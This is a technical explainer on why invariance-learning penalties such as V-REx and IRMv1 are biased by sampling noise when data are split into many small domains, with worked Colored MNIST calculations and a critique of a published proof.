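# Why invariance-learning objectives can fail with very many training domains and few samples in each

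## What invariance learning measures, and what small domains do to the measurement

Invariance learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training a predictor that keeps working when its data change. These methods compare training data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or users, instead of pooling them as ordinary training does. A pattern that is equally strong in every hospital so far will probably hold in the next one, while a pattern whose strength varies may not. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, describe the aim as using the differences between training sources to find predictive structure that survives a change of distribution. They observe that methods that share this principle can behave very differently in practice.

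Invariance-learning objectives can fail partly because comparing hospitals requires estimating how well the model does in each, and an estimate from thirty patients is imprecise. Some datasets have thousands of domains of about that size.

### Domains, risk and two kinds of feature

A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on follow a different distribution from its training data. This section concerns domain generalisation, where the model has to work in domains that were absent from training. Accuracy can fall sharply in such domains. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard tumour detector on tissue images from several hospitals. It reached 93.2% accuracy on new images from those hospitals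 and 70.3% on images from another one.

A model's risk in a domain is its expected loss over all the data the domain could produce. Researchers can't observe this risk, but they can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the samples drawn from the domain.

An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every domain. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this using conditional distributions. Given the invariant features, the outcome has the same distribution in every domain, even if the features are common in one domain and rare in another. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes between domains. In a study across several hospitals, for example, a variable may predict the treatment outcome only because of local workflow or patient mix, and then it is of little use in a new hospital.

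Standard training cannot tell the two apart. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest average training loss and ignores which domain each sample came from, so it favours a spurious feature if that feature predicts better on the pooled data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small regression example. A cause X₁ produces the label Y with added noise, and Y produces an effect X₂ with added noise of variance 1. Both X₁ and the noise in Y have variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The slope of Y on X₁ is exactly 1 in both domains. The slope of Y on X₂ is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so X₂ is spurious, though its slope varies only slightly. But X₂ tracks Y far more closely than X₁ does, and a regression on both variables puts over 90% of the weight on X₂. More data from the same two domains would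 not change this. If a new domain sets X₂ in some other way, the predictions can be wrong by any amount.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test case is an image version of the same trap. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in three steps:

1. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flipped that label with probability 0.25 to get the final one.
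3. They coloured the digit red or green to match the final label, except that they swapped the colour with probability 0.1 in one training domain, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

Shape is therefore the invariant feature and colour the spurious one. The accuracy to expect from each simple rule follows directly.

| Rule | Training domain with 90% colour agreement | Training domain with 80% colour agreement | Test domain |
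|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Colour predicts the label correctly on 85% of the pooled training data, and shape on 75%. When the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so a model given both still predicts from colour. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that ERM would do this even with infinite data. The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained gave results close to those in the table. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Its training score is slightly above the 85% possible from colour alone, presumably because the network had memorised some of the label noise. Their invariance method scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network given only grey images, which could not use colour, scored 73.0% at test.

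The gain from invariance learning depends on how the experimenter chooses the method's settings. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports results from the DomainBed test suite, with settings chosen using only data from the training domains. ERM and two invariance methods all scored about 52% on the suite's version of Colored MNIST. So invariance methods can fail to improve on ERM for reasons unrelated to domain size.

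### What the penalties do with unlimited data

Invariance objectives keep the average loss and add a penalty for differences between domains. Write T for the number of domains and Rₜ(f) for the risk of model f in domain t. With domains of equal size and unlimited data, ERM minimises

(1/T) Σₜ Rₜ(f).

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduced V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, which adds the variance of the risks across domains:

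(1/T) Σₜ Rₜ(f) + λ · Varₜ[Rₜ(f)].

The penalty weight λ sets how much the second term counts. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM, and as λ grows the equality of the risks comes to matter more than their level. (The original formula has the sum of the risks where this one has the average. For a fixed T that only rescales λ, but anyone who compares runs with different numbers of domains should know which form the code uses.)

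Colored MNIST provides an example, with the error rate as the loss for simplicity. A model that follows colour has risks of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two domains, with an average of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. A model that follows shape has a risk of 0.25 in both domains, so its variance is zero. The objective is 0.15 + 0.0025λ for the colour model and 0.25 for the shape model, so the shape model has the lower objective when λ is above 40. The method is designed to select this model despite its higher training loss. The variance of the true risks, 0.0025 for colour and zero for shape, is the between-domain variance, τ², which the penalty is meant to detect.

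The null predictor, which ignores its input and always gives the same uninformative output, also has zero variance, so it is perfectly invariant but useless. Only the average-loss term rules it out. Its error is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the predictor that uses shape, so its objective is worse at every λ.

IRMv1 gets at invariance by another route. The principle that Arjovsky and colleagues started from, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), is to find a representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every domain. Each domain then poses an optimisation problem of its own inside the main one, which makes the whole very hard to solve. IRMv1 is their practical substitute. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixes w at 1, and penalises the squared slope of each domain's risk at that point:

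(1/T) Σₜ { Rₜ(f) + λ · [dRₜ(w·f)/dw at w = 1]² }.

For the usual convex losses, a slope of zero means that no rescaling of the output would lower the loss in that domain. Suppose the model's output is the log-odds of the label, and the model follows colour with 85% confidence. In the domain where colour is right 90% of the time, the model is underconfident, and the best multiplier is about 1.27. In the domain where colour is right 80% of the time, it is overconfident, and the best multiplier is about 0.80. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slopes at w = 1 are −0.087 and +0.087, so the penalty is positive. A model that follows shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both domains, so its penalty is zero. The null predictor's penalty is also zero, because an output of zero stays zero under any multiplier, so again the average loss has to exclude it.

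The two penalties can favour different features when some domains are intrinsically noisier than others. In the regression example above, a model that uses the true cause X₁ has a mean squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, because the label is noisier in the second. A model that uses X₂ with a slope of 0.96 has errors of about 0.95 and 0.99. The variance penalty therefore favours the spurious feature, even with plenty of data. IRMv1 gives X₁ a penalty of zero, since its best slope is 1 in both domains. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that REx performs poorly and IRM succeeds when label noise varies between domains. This problem does not arise in Colored MNIST, where the label noise is 25% in every domain.

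Apart from that case, the results for unlimited data are reassuring. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, analyse a minimal setting with one invariant and one spurious feature. They note that with infinitely many samples per domain, REx gives the invariant feature no penalty and the spurious feature a clear one. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a simplified model where each feature has a known sensitivity to the domain. One class of penalty removes a sensitive feature once λ passes a finite threshold, but no value of λ removes a feature whose sensitivity is exactly zero. Both results depend on the invariant feature having exactly zero sensitivity to the domain. In practice, the penalty is a plug-in penalty, computed from empirical risks, and the empirical risks of an invariant feature are never exactly equal across domains.

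### Where small domains come from

Colored MNIST has two training domains of about 25,000 images each, and at that size the difference between risk and empirical risk hardly matters. Many real datasets have many more domains and far fewer samples in each. Lin and colleagues took the server records in the table below from the cloud servers of the payment company Alipay, and the task is to predict whether processor use will exceed a threshold. The other four rows come from the WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues and count training and test data together.

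| Data | Domain | Domains | Samples | Average per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | hospital | 5 | 455,954 | about 91,000 |
| Wildlife photos | camera | 323 | 203,029 | about 630 |
| Server records | minute of the day | 1,440 | 43,200 | 30 |
| Python files | code repository | 8,421 | 150,000 | about 18 |
| Molecules | structural scaffold | 120,084 | 437,929 | about 3.6 |

The averages overstate how much data the small domains have. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that the largest domain in the wildlife photos is 3,490 times the size of the smallest. It adds that some domains commonly have little data, as when a specialised hospital sees fewer patients than a general one.

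The number of domains is often also a choice. Records carry a device number, a department, a user name and a timestamp, any of which could serve as the domain label, and Creager and colleagues note that it is unclear how best to define domains from such information. Time is the extreme case because it has no natural unit, and dividing it into short enough intervals leaves one sample per domain.

### Splitting data is different from adding domains

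"More domains" can mean two things, and advice that is right for one is wrong for the other. Let n be the total number of samples, T the number of domains, and m the number of samples per domain, so that m = n/T when the domains are equal in size.

In the first case, n stays fixed and the data are divided into more domains, so T rises and m falls. Lin and colleagues do this to Colored MNIST, dividing its 50,000 training images into as many as 1,024 domains of about 49 images each. Half of the new domains come from the original domain with 90% colour agreement and half from the one with 80%, so the data still contain only two distinct distributions. The split adds no information about colour, but it makes each domain's empirical risk a noisier estimate, because the variance of its error is inversely proportional to m. A model that follows shape and has 75% accuracy in every domain may classify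 41 of 49 images correctly in one domain and 33 in the next by chance.

In the second case, someone collects new domains of the same size as the old ones, so T rises, m stays fixed, and n grows in proportion to T. A version of Colored MNIST with 1,024 domains of 25,000 images would hold 25.6 million images, and each domain could have its own rate of colour agreement. Each risk estimate would be as good as before, and there would be far more of them to compare.

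The theory that supports using many domains belongs to the second case. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, for linear models, that invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if there are enough training domains, and the number needed grows with the number of input dimensions. The corresponding theorem for REx requires three distinct interventions on every input variable. Both results assume that the true distributions are known, and both require domains that really differ. Arjovsky and colleagues say that two random subsets of one large dataset are not diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. Wu and colleagues treat the number of domains and the number of samples per domain as separate quantities when they analyse how fast their method converges.

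Real data can fall between the two cases. Lin and colleagues group the Alipay records by hour, which gives 1,800 samples per domain, and by minute, which gives 30. If the relation between traffic and processor use drifts within the hour, grouping by minute captures real variation that grouping by hour averages away, so τ² may rise while m falls. A random split lowers m without raising τ². Splitting on a badly chosen variable may even do harm, since Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can create spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the method was meant to find.

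An invariance penalty has to distinguish a feature whose relation to the label changes across domains from one whose measured risks differ only by chance. The question is when it can still do so as a fixed amount of data is split into more and smaller domains.

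## How large the sampling noise in a variance penalty is

V-REx has to use the variance of the empirical risks in place of τ². On average, this variance exceeds τ² by σ²/m, where σ² is the within-domain loss variance and m is the number of samples per domain.

### From one domain's error to the expected penalty

Choose a model first, and only then draw m independent samples from each of T domains. The empirical risk in domain t is the true risk plus an error:

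R̂ₜ = Rₜ + εₜ.

The error has mean zero, and its variance is σ²/m because averaging m independent losses divides their variance by m. If the loss is the error rate, each sample's loss is 0 or 1, and a model with error rate p has σ² = p(1 − p). The model that follows shape in Colored MNIST has p = 0.25, so its σ² is 0.1875. With 49 images per domain, its measured error rate has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

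The next step is to work out what these errors add to the variance. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, point out that the variance of a set of risks equals, up to a constant, the average squared difference between them. For the usual sample variance, with T − 1 in the denominator, the constant is one half and the average runs over all pairs of distinct domains. So it is enough to look at one pair, s and t. Their empirical risks differ by (Rₛ − Rₜ) + (εₛ − εₜ). Square this and average over all the samples that could have turned up. The cross term vanishes because the errors have mean zero, and each error contributes its own variance:

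E[(R̂ₛ − R̂ₜ)²] = (Rₛ − Rₜ)² + 2σ²/m.

Halving this and averaging over all pairs gives the central formula:

**E[sample variance of the empirical risks] = τ² + σ²/m.**

Positive and negative errors do not cancel, because the penalty squares them.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derive the same result for a question about fairness, which is how much a classifier's accuracy varies between demographic groups. Their version replaces σ²/m with the average of the groups' sampling variances, so it also covers groups that differ in size or noisiness. They trace the estimator that follows from this result to a 1954 paper by William Cochran.

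The choice of denominator matters only when there are few domains. Dividing by T instead of T − 1 multiplies the variance by (T − 1)/T, which is 0.5 for two domains and 0.999 for a thousand. The value τ² = 0.0025 for the colour model comes from dividing by T. Dividing by T − 1 would give 0.005 for the original two domains and about 0.0025 after splitting them into many.

The formula can be checked against the case of one sample per domain. The colour model has an error rate of 0.10 in half of the domains and 0.20 in the other half, so its σ² is 0.09 and 0.16 respectively, or 0.125 on average. The formula gives 0.0025 + 0.125 = 0.1275. Every empirical risk is 0 or 1, and 15% of them are 1, so their variance is 0.15 × 0.85, which is also 0.1275. The penalty therefore depends only on the average error rate and contains no information about differences between domains.

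### Splitting a fixed dataset

With m = n/T, the expected penalty becomes

τ² + σ²T/n.

The noise grows in proportion to the number of domains, while τ² stays the same under a random split. The table compares the noise for the shape model (σ² = 0.1875) with τ² for the colour model, using 50,000 images.

| Domains (T) | Samples per domain (m) | Noise, σ²T/n | Signal, τ² | Noise ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
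| 2 | 25,000 | 0.0000075 | 0.0025 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.000375 | 0.0025 | 0.15 |
| 1,024 | about 49 | 0.00384 | 0.0025 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0375 | 0.0025 | 15 |

Noise equals signal when m = σ²/τ², which here is 75 samples per domain, or about 667 domains. This value of m does not depend on n, so a dataset a hundred times larger can support a hundred times as many domains, with 75 samples in each.

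The break-even point of 75 is specific to this example, and it compares the shape model's noise with the colour model's signal. For the colour model alone, with σ² = 0.125, the break-even point is 50. It also depends on the loss function. Classifiers usually train on the logarithmic loss, which gives σ² ≈ 0.226 and τ² ≈ 0.0075 for a shape model with 75% confidence and a colour model with 85% confidence, so the break-even point falls to about 30.

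Smaller differences between domains require far more samples in each, because the break-even point is inversely proportional to τ². The colour model's risks deviate from their mean by 5 percentage points, which puts the break-even point for the error rate at 75 samples per domain. It would rise to about 470 if they deviated by 2 points, and to 1,875 at 1 point. A model with 90% accuracy on the Alipay server records has σ² = 0.09. Grouping those records by minute, with 30 in each domain, gives noise of 0.003, so the measured error rates scatter by about 5.5 percentage points through chance alone. Grouping them by hour, with 1,800 in each domain, reduces the scatter to 0.7 points.

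Lum and colleagues simulated a split of this kind. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, set each group's true accuracy, drew the number of correct classifications at random, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The measured disparity was always too high, and the excess grew with the number of groups. In one setting, every group had a true accuracy of 90%, so there was no real disparity, but the formula gives a spurious variance of 0.00009 for 5 groups and 0.0027 for 150, which is thirty times as large.

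Other measures of spread have the same problem. The simulation covered six, including the mean absolute deviation and the gap between the best and worst group, and sampling noise inflated all of them. This matters for MM-REx, the minimax relative of V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, because its objective combines the sum of the risks with the risk of the worst domain. The largest of many noisy estimates is usually far above the true value. With 1,024 domains of 49 images each, the shape model's worst measured error rate would be around 0.45, though its true error rate is 0.25 in every domain.

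Some of the penalty's error does not come from sampling. Wong and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which some digits have noisier labels than others, and gave the domains different mixtures of digits. On an idealised dataset with just two features, digit and colour, a model that used only the digit had a variance penalty of 0.0011, compared with 0.0004 for one that used only colour. This error comes from the unequal label noise across domains discussed earlier, and larger domains do not reduce it.

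### The same noise as a sum over domains

Lin and colleagues multiply the whole V-REx objective by T, which turns the average loss into a sum. The expected penalty, before the weight λ, becomes

Tτ² + T²σ²/n.

They describe the signal as linear in the number of domains T and the noise as quadratic, and conclude that noise dominates when T is large. That is correct for a fixed n, but it restates the earlier result in different units. The ratio of noise to signal is still σ²T/(nτ²), and the loss term has also grown by a factor of T. If each new domain instead brings its own m samples, then n = mT, the noise is Tσ²/m, and the signal and the noise both grow linearly.

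The paper also states that V-REx can fail once T exceeds the order of √n, even though each domain then holds about √n samples. This threshold does not follow from the formula in the main text. It comes from the appendix, which has σ/√n in place of σ²/n. The main text is correct, because the penalty contains squared errors. With 50,000 images, √n means about 224 domains of 224 images, and the noise is a third of the signal in the Colored MNIST example. With 5 million images, it means 2,236 domains of 2,236 images, and the noise falls to about 3% of the signal. A threshold in T proportional to n, which means a fixed number of samples per domain, fits the mathematics better. The argument about domains with only a few samples each holds with either threshold.

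### Bias and fluctuation

The term σ²/m is a bias, the average amount by which the penalty exceeds τ² over many repetitions of the experiment. In any one repetition, the penalty also differs somewhat from its own average, and more data affects this error differently from the bias.

Giles (2013), in *whats variance of sample variance*, gives the size of the fluctuation for normally distributed values. If T values have variance v, their sample variance has a variance of 2v²/(T − 1). For an invariant model with τ² = 0 and Gaussian errors, v is σ²/m, so the standard deviation of the penalty is

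(σ²/m) · √(2/(T − 1)).

Suppose a researcher keeps collecting new domains of 50 images each and computes the penalty of the shape model.

| Domains | Total images | Bias | Fluctuation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.00375 | 0.00177 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.00375 | 0.00053 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.00375 | 0.00017 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.00375 | 0.00005 |

A thousand times more data reduces the penalty's fluctuation but not its bias, so the penalty concentrates more tightly around 0.00375 instead of the correct value of zero. Reducing the bias requires more samples in each domain.

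If the researcher instead splits a fixed dataset into more domains, both errors grow. The bias grows in proportion to T, while the fluctuation, roughly σ²√(2T)/n, grows with the square root of T. At 10,000 domains of 5 images each, the bias is 15 times the signal, while the fluctuation is about a fifth of the signal. Most of the error is therefore predictable, and the researcher could in principle subtract an estimate of the bias.

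The bias can affect the choice between the shape model and the colour model because σ² depends on the model as well as the data. It is 0.1875 for the shape model and 0.125 for the colour model. If the bias were the same for every model, it would only add a constant to the objective, which would not move the minimum.

Unlike the bias formula, the fluctuation formula assumes that errors are normally distributed. Rosenthal derives a general version that includes the excess kurtosis γ, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. For the usual sample variance, this version replaces 2/(T − 1) with 2/(T − 1) + γ/T. Averaging m losses divides their excess kurtosis by m, so the correction is negligible for error rates with 50 images per domain. It can be large for a loss that is usually small but occasionally very large. If single losses have an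 excess kurtosis of 100 and each domain has 5 samples, γ is 20 and the fluctuation is more than three times the Gaussian value.

When τ² is above zero, its estimate also varies because the domains in the dataset are only a sample of the domains that exist. If the true risks are normally distributed, an estimate of τ² from ten randomly chosen domains has a standard deviation of 47% of τ², even with unlimited data in each domain. An estimate from a few very large domains therefore has almost no bias but can still be far from the variance across domains in general.

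### Domains of unequal size

With m₁, m₂ and so on for the individual domain sizes, and the same σ² in each, the bias becomes

σ² · (1/T) Σₜ 1/mₜ.

When domains differ in size, the average of 1/mₜ replaces 1/m, and small domains contribute the most to it. In their simulations, Lum and colleagues compare 100 groups of 50 people with 100 groups whose sizes rise evenly from 10 to 90, so both sets total 5,000 people. With a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the bias is 0.0032 for equal sizes and about 0.0044 for unequal ones. Groups of fewer than 30 people make up a quarter of the unequal groups and contain a tenth of the people, but they produce about half of the bias.

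Real datasets are much more uneven. In the WILDS wildlife photos, the smallest domain contributes 3,490 times as much to the bias as the largest if the loss is equally variable in both. A noise estimate based on the average domain size is therefore too low. The number of domains is also an unreliable guide to the bias. Lum and colleagues warn that a variable with a few groups of very different sizes may have a larger bias than one with many equal groups.

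They also show the effect in census records of 48,842 people, using a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the test data, the largest age group had 27% of the people and the smallest had 0.1%, or about 15 people. The plain variance indicated, with high statistical confidence, that the true positive rate differed between age groups and between racial groups. Once the researchers allowed for sampling noise, the intervals included zero. A true positive rate depends only on the people who actually earn more than $50,000, so the relevant m was even smaller than the group size.

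Weighting each domain by its size can limit the influence of small domains. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* contrasts two standard estimators, one that starts from the unweighted variance of the study results and one that starts from a weighted variance. For domain risks with weights mₜ/n, the expected noise is σ²(T − 1)/n however uneven the sizes are, which is almost exactly the value for equal domains. But the weights also change the signal, so a spurious feature that fails only in small hospitals would hardly affect the penalty.

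### Conditions on the samples and the model

In these formulas, m is the number of samples in each average when the program computes the penalty. If training uses small random batches with 20 samples from each domain, the expected noise at every step is σ²/20, even if each domain has thousands of samples.

The samples within a domain also have to be independent. Ten photos of the same animal taken a second apart carry little more information than one. If the losses of any two samples in a domain have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (σ²/m)(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 30 samples and a correlation of 0.1, this variance is 3.9 times σ²/m, as if the domain held about 8 independent samples.

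The most restrictive condition is that the model is fixed before the samples are drawn. Lin and colleagues meet it in their theory by comparing a few fixed choices of feature. A neural network violates it during training because it is fitted to the same samples used to compute the penalty, so the errors εₜ no longer have mean zero. A network that memorises every training label has zero empirical risk in every domain, so its plug-in penalty is zero whatever its true risks are. A network that memorises only some labels can also lower the penalty by fitting chance differences between domains. The training penalty may then be well below τ² + σ²/m. The formula holds again on fresh samples from the same domains, with τ² and σ² defined for the trained network.

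## When the noise changes which feature is selected

Sampling noise raises the V-REx penalty of almost every model, but the choice between two models depends only on the difference between their objectives. If R is a model's average risk, its expected objective is

R + λ · (τ² + σ²/m).

Now compare a model that uses an invariant feature with one that uses a spurious feature. Let Rᵥ and σᵥ² be the average risk and loss variance of the first model, and Rₛ and σₛ² those of the second. Only the second has a between-domain variance τ². The invariant model has the lower expected objective when

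λ · [τ² − (σᵥ² − σₛ²)/m] > Rᵥ − Rₛ.

If the two models have equal loss variances, the noise cancels and the condition is the same as with unlimited data, even if the noise is 15 times the signal. So noise can reverse the expected ranking only if the invariant model has the larger loss variance, and small domains help that model if its loss variance is smaller.

The penalties also fluctuate around their averages from one dataset to another, but with 50,000 images these fluctuations matter little. Suppose the shape and colour models both had σ² = 0.1875. The difference between their penalties would average 0.0025 for any number of domains. Its standard deviation would be about 0.0003 with 1,024 domains and 0.0008 with 10,000, so chance alone would rarely change which model has the smaller penalty.

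The cancellation also requires the penalty to be the variance itself. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance in V-REx with its square root, the standard deviation, so that λ has a clear meaning. The square of λ is then the size of a set of reweightings of the training domains, and the method guards against the worst reweighting in that set. But equal noise does not cancel under a square root. With unlimited data, the colour model's penalty is 0.05 and the shape model's is zero, so shape has the lower objective when λ is above 2. Adding the same noise of 0.00384 to both variances raises the penalties to 0.080 and 0.062. The shape model's penalty is still smaller, but λ now has to exceed 5.7 for shape to have the lower objective.

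### What Lin and colleagues prove

Lin and colleagues give a formal result on this kind of reversal in their Proposition 1. In their model, the input is two numbers, an invariant feature and a spurious feature. A mask determines whether the classifier receives the invariant feature, the spurious feature, both or neither. REx succeeds if the invariant-only mask has the lowest objective value of the four.

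They assume that the risk of the spurious-only model varies between domains according to a normal distribution, and that the risk of the invariant-only model is the same in every domain. The loss on a single sample differs from the domain's risk by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Each mask has its own σ, drawn from an exponential distribution. The domains are equal in size.

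According to the proposition, if n/T grows without limit, the invariant mask has a lower expected objective than the spurious mask with probability approaching 1. But if T exceeds a certain multiple of √n, the spurious mask has the lower expected objective with probability at least 1/4.

The 1/4 is a probability over the draw of the two noise levels, not a failure rate over datasets or training runs. The expected objectives already average over the domains and samples with the noise levels held fixed, so only the noise levels are random. In a quarter of the hypothetical learning problems drawn this way, the invariant feature has a much noisier loss. In any actual problem, the noise levels are fixed, and so is the order of the expected objectives. Both levels come from the same distribution, so the invariant feature has the noisier loss in half of the problems. Noise therefore can't reverse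 the expected penalties with a probability above 1/2, however small the domains are.

The model uses an exponential distribution for convenience, and a different distribution would give a different probability. A more serious weakness is that the model draws the noise level independently of the average loss, although the two are linked in practice. When the loss is the error rate p, σ² is p(1 − p), so a more accurate predictor also has a less variable loss. Spurious features are dangerous because they are more accurate in training, so under this loss the noise always puts the invariant feature at a disadvantage. Under other losses, a lower average loss can come with more noise.

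### The proof and a corrected threshold

The two halves of the proposition contradict each other. Let T be a large enough multiple of √n for the second half to apply. Then n/T is also proportional to √n and grows without limit, so the first half implies that the probability of success approaches 1, while the second half implies that the probability of failure is at least 1/4.

The first half is correct if λ is large enough for the signal to outweigh the difference in average loss, because noise becomes negligible as the domains grow. The proof assumes roughly this, but it drops λ, which multiplies the signal in one line and is missing from the final expression. In Colored MNIST, the assumption fails at λ = 1 and holds only when λ is at least 40.

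The second half goes wrong in the appendix, only partly because of the unsquared errors already mentioned. Adding T errors of size σ/√m gives σT^1.5/√n, but the appendix has σT²/√n. Comparing that total with a signal proportional to T produces the threshold of order √n. With the exponent of 1.5, the threshold would have been proportional to n, even with unsquared errors.

The appendix also contains two less important errors. It adds some terms that should partly cancel, which makes no difference when T is large. Its threshold also uses the 1/4 quantile of the difference between the two noise levels, which is negative; the correct one is the 3/4 quantile.

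To find the correct threshold, set the two expected penalties equal:

σᵥ²/m = τ² + σₛ²/m.

This gives m = (σᵥ² − σₛ²)/τ², or in terms of the number of domains,

**T = nτ² / (σᵥ² − σₛ²).**

The threshold on T is linear in n, so it corresponds to a fixed number of samples per domain. If T is above the threshold and the spurious feature also has the lower average loss, no value of λ selects the invariant feature. If σᵥ² is no larger than σₛ², there is no threshold. At the break-even point σ²/τ² from the previous section, one model's noise equals the signal. Selection depends instead on the difference between two models' noise, which may be much smaller or have the opposite sign.

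A version of the proposition survives this correction. Keep the exponential distribution and let s be its mean. The probability that noise reverses the expected penalties is then

½ · [(1 + a)e⁻ᵃ − a²E₁(a)], with a = (τ/s)√m,

where E₁ is the exponential integral, a standard function. The probability approaches 1/2 when mτ²/s² is tiny. It is 26% when that ratio is 1, 11% when it is 4, and 4% when it is 9. It is at least 1/4 as long as each domain has no more than about 1.08 s²/τ² samples. So the claim of a constant probability of failure holds for domains of a fixed small size, but not for domains that grow like √n.

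The result also holds with one sample per domain, the case Lin and colleagues use to open the proof in an earlier version of the paper. The expected penalties are then in the wrong order whenever σᵥ² − σₛ² exceeds τ². This condition doesn't depend on n, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

The proof compares only two of the four masks and leaves out the one that shows both features. In the appendix, the mask that shows neither feature has its own random noise level, like the others. But a classifier that receives neither feature gives every sample the same output. If it assigns a probability of 50% to each of two classes, its logarithmic loss is the same for every sample, so its σ is zero.

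### Colored MNIST with the error rate as the loss

Colored MNIST has known accuracies, so its actual noise levels can replace the random ones. The figures from here on are new calculations from the noise formula and the dataset's construction, not published results. They assume 50,000 images, half from each original domain, split randomly into equal parts.

Start with the error rate as the loss. The expected penalty is 0.1875/m for the shape model and 0.0025 + 0.125/m for the colour model. The two are equal at m = 25, which means 2,000 domains. The shape model has an average error 0.10 higher, so it has the lower objective only if

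λ > 40 / (1 − 25/m).

| Domains | Samples per domain | Shape penalty | Colour penalty | λ needed to select shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 40 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0028 | 42 |
| 512 | about 98 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 | 54 |
| 1,024 | about 49 | 0.0038 | 0.0051 | 82 |
| 1,500 | about 33 | 0.0056 | 0.0063 | 160 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | none |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.0188 | 0.0150 | none |

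The required λ hardly changes up to a few hundred domains, but it doubles by 1,024 and becomes infinite at 2,000. Beyond that, the colour model has both the lower average loss and the lower expected penalty, so raising λ in response to poor results only increases that model's advantage.

Near the threshold, chance can change which feature is selected. With 1,024 domains and λ = 100, the expected objectives are 0.634 for the shape model and 0.656 for the colour model. The difference of 0.022 has a standard deviation of about 0.026, so the colour model would have the lower objective in roughly one dataset in five.

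These thresholds assume a choice between two rules, but a model could also combine the features. For example, it could predict the second class only when shape and colour both indicate it. This rule's error rate is 17.5% in one original domain and 22.5% in the other, so its τ² is 0.000625, a quarter of the colour model's. Its σ² is about 0.159, which is lower than the shape model's.

With unlimited data, the shape rule beats this mixed rule when λ is above 80, but with 1,024 domains λ has to be above about 1,000. Below 45 samples per domain, the mixed rule has both the lower expected penalty and the lower loss, so the shape rule cannot beat it at any λ. Comparing just two rules therefore understates how early the failure starts.

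### The logarithmic loss and the null predictor

Networks do not train on the error rate directly, because small changes in the weights usually leave it unchanged. With the logarithmic loss, the result depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose the shape model gives each answer 75% confidence and the colour model 85%, so that both are calibrated on the pooled data.

| Predictor | Average loss | τ² | σ² |
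|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 75% confidence | 0.562 | 0 | 0.226 |
| Colour, 85% confidence | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.376 |
| Null, 50% confidence | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The colour model now has the noisier loss, although it makes fewer mistakes. Its loss is 0.16 on a correct answer and 1.90 on a wrong one, a much wider gap than the shape model's 0.29 and 1.39. The wider gap adds more noise than the smaller number of mistakes removes.

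Noise doesn't favour colour at any domain size here, so the reversal in Proposition 1 does not occur between these two predictors. The λ needed to select shape over colour falls from about 19 with unlimited data to 13 with 1,024 domains.

The null predictor benefits instead, because its loss is ln 2, or 0.693, on every image, so its objective is 0.693 whatever the values of λ and m. The shape model's objective is 0.562 + 0.226λ/m, which exceeds 0.693 when λ is above about 0.58m. This requires a λ of more than 14,000 with two domains, but 28 is enough with 1,024. Below about 12 samples per domain, no λ gives this shape model a lower objective than both the colour model and the null predictor.

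Such values of λ are common in practice: *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that λ tends to be above 100 in the better-performing models. At λ = 100, the null predictor beats the shape model once each domain has fewer than about 173 images, which happens when the data is split into only about 290 domains. The average loss rules out the null predictor at every λ when data is unlimited, but not when domains are small.

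*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* warns that REx can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere when some examples are noisier than others, because REx does not distinguish a poor fit from noise inherent in the data. Sampling noise can produce the same result even when all domains are equally hard.

The effect on training is visible in the gradient of the objective, which *Understanding Domain Generalization* derives. Each domain's gradient enters the update with a weight proportional to

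1 + 2λ(R̂ₜ − R̄),

where R̄ is the average of the empirical risks. If a domain's risk is far enough below average, its weight is negative and the update pushes its loss up. The paper presents this as the way V-REx removes features that work in only some domains.

At λ = 100, a domain's weight is negative when its risk is more than 0.005 below average. With 49 images per domain, the shape model's measured risks vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.068. Nearly half of the domains would therefore have negative weights, even though none is easier than the rest. A domain one standard deviation below average would have a weight of about −13, compared with +1 under ERM.

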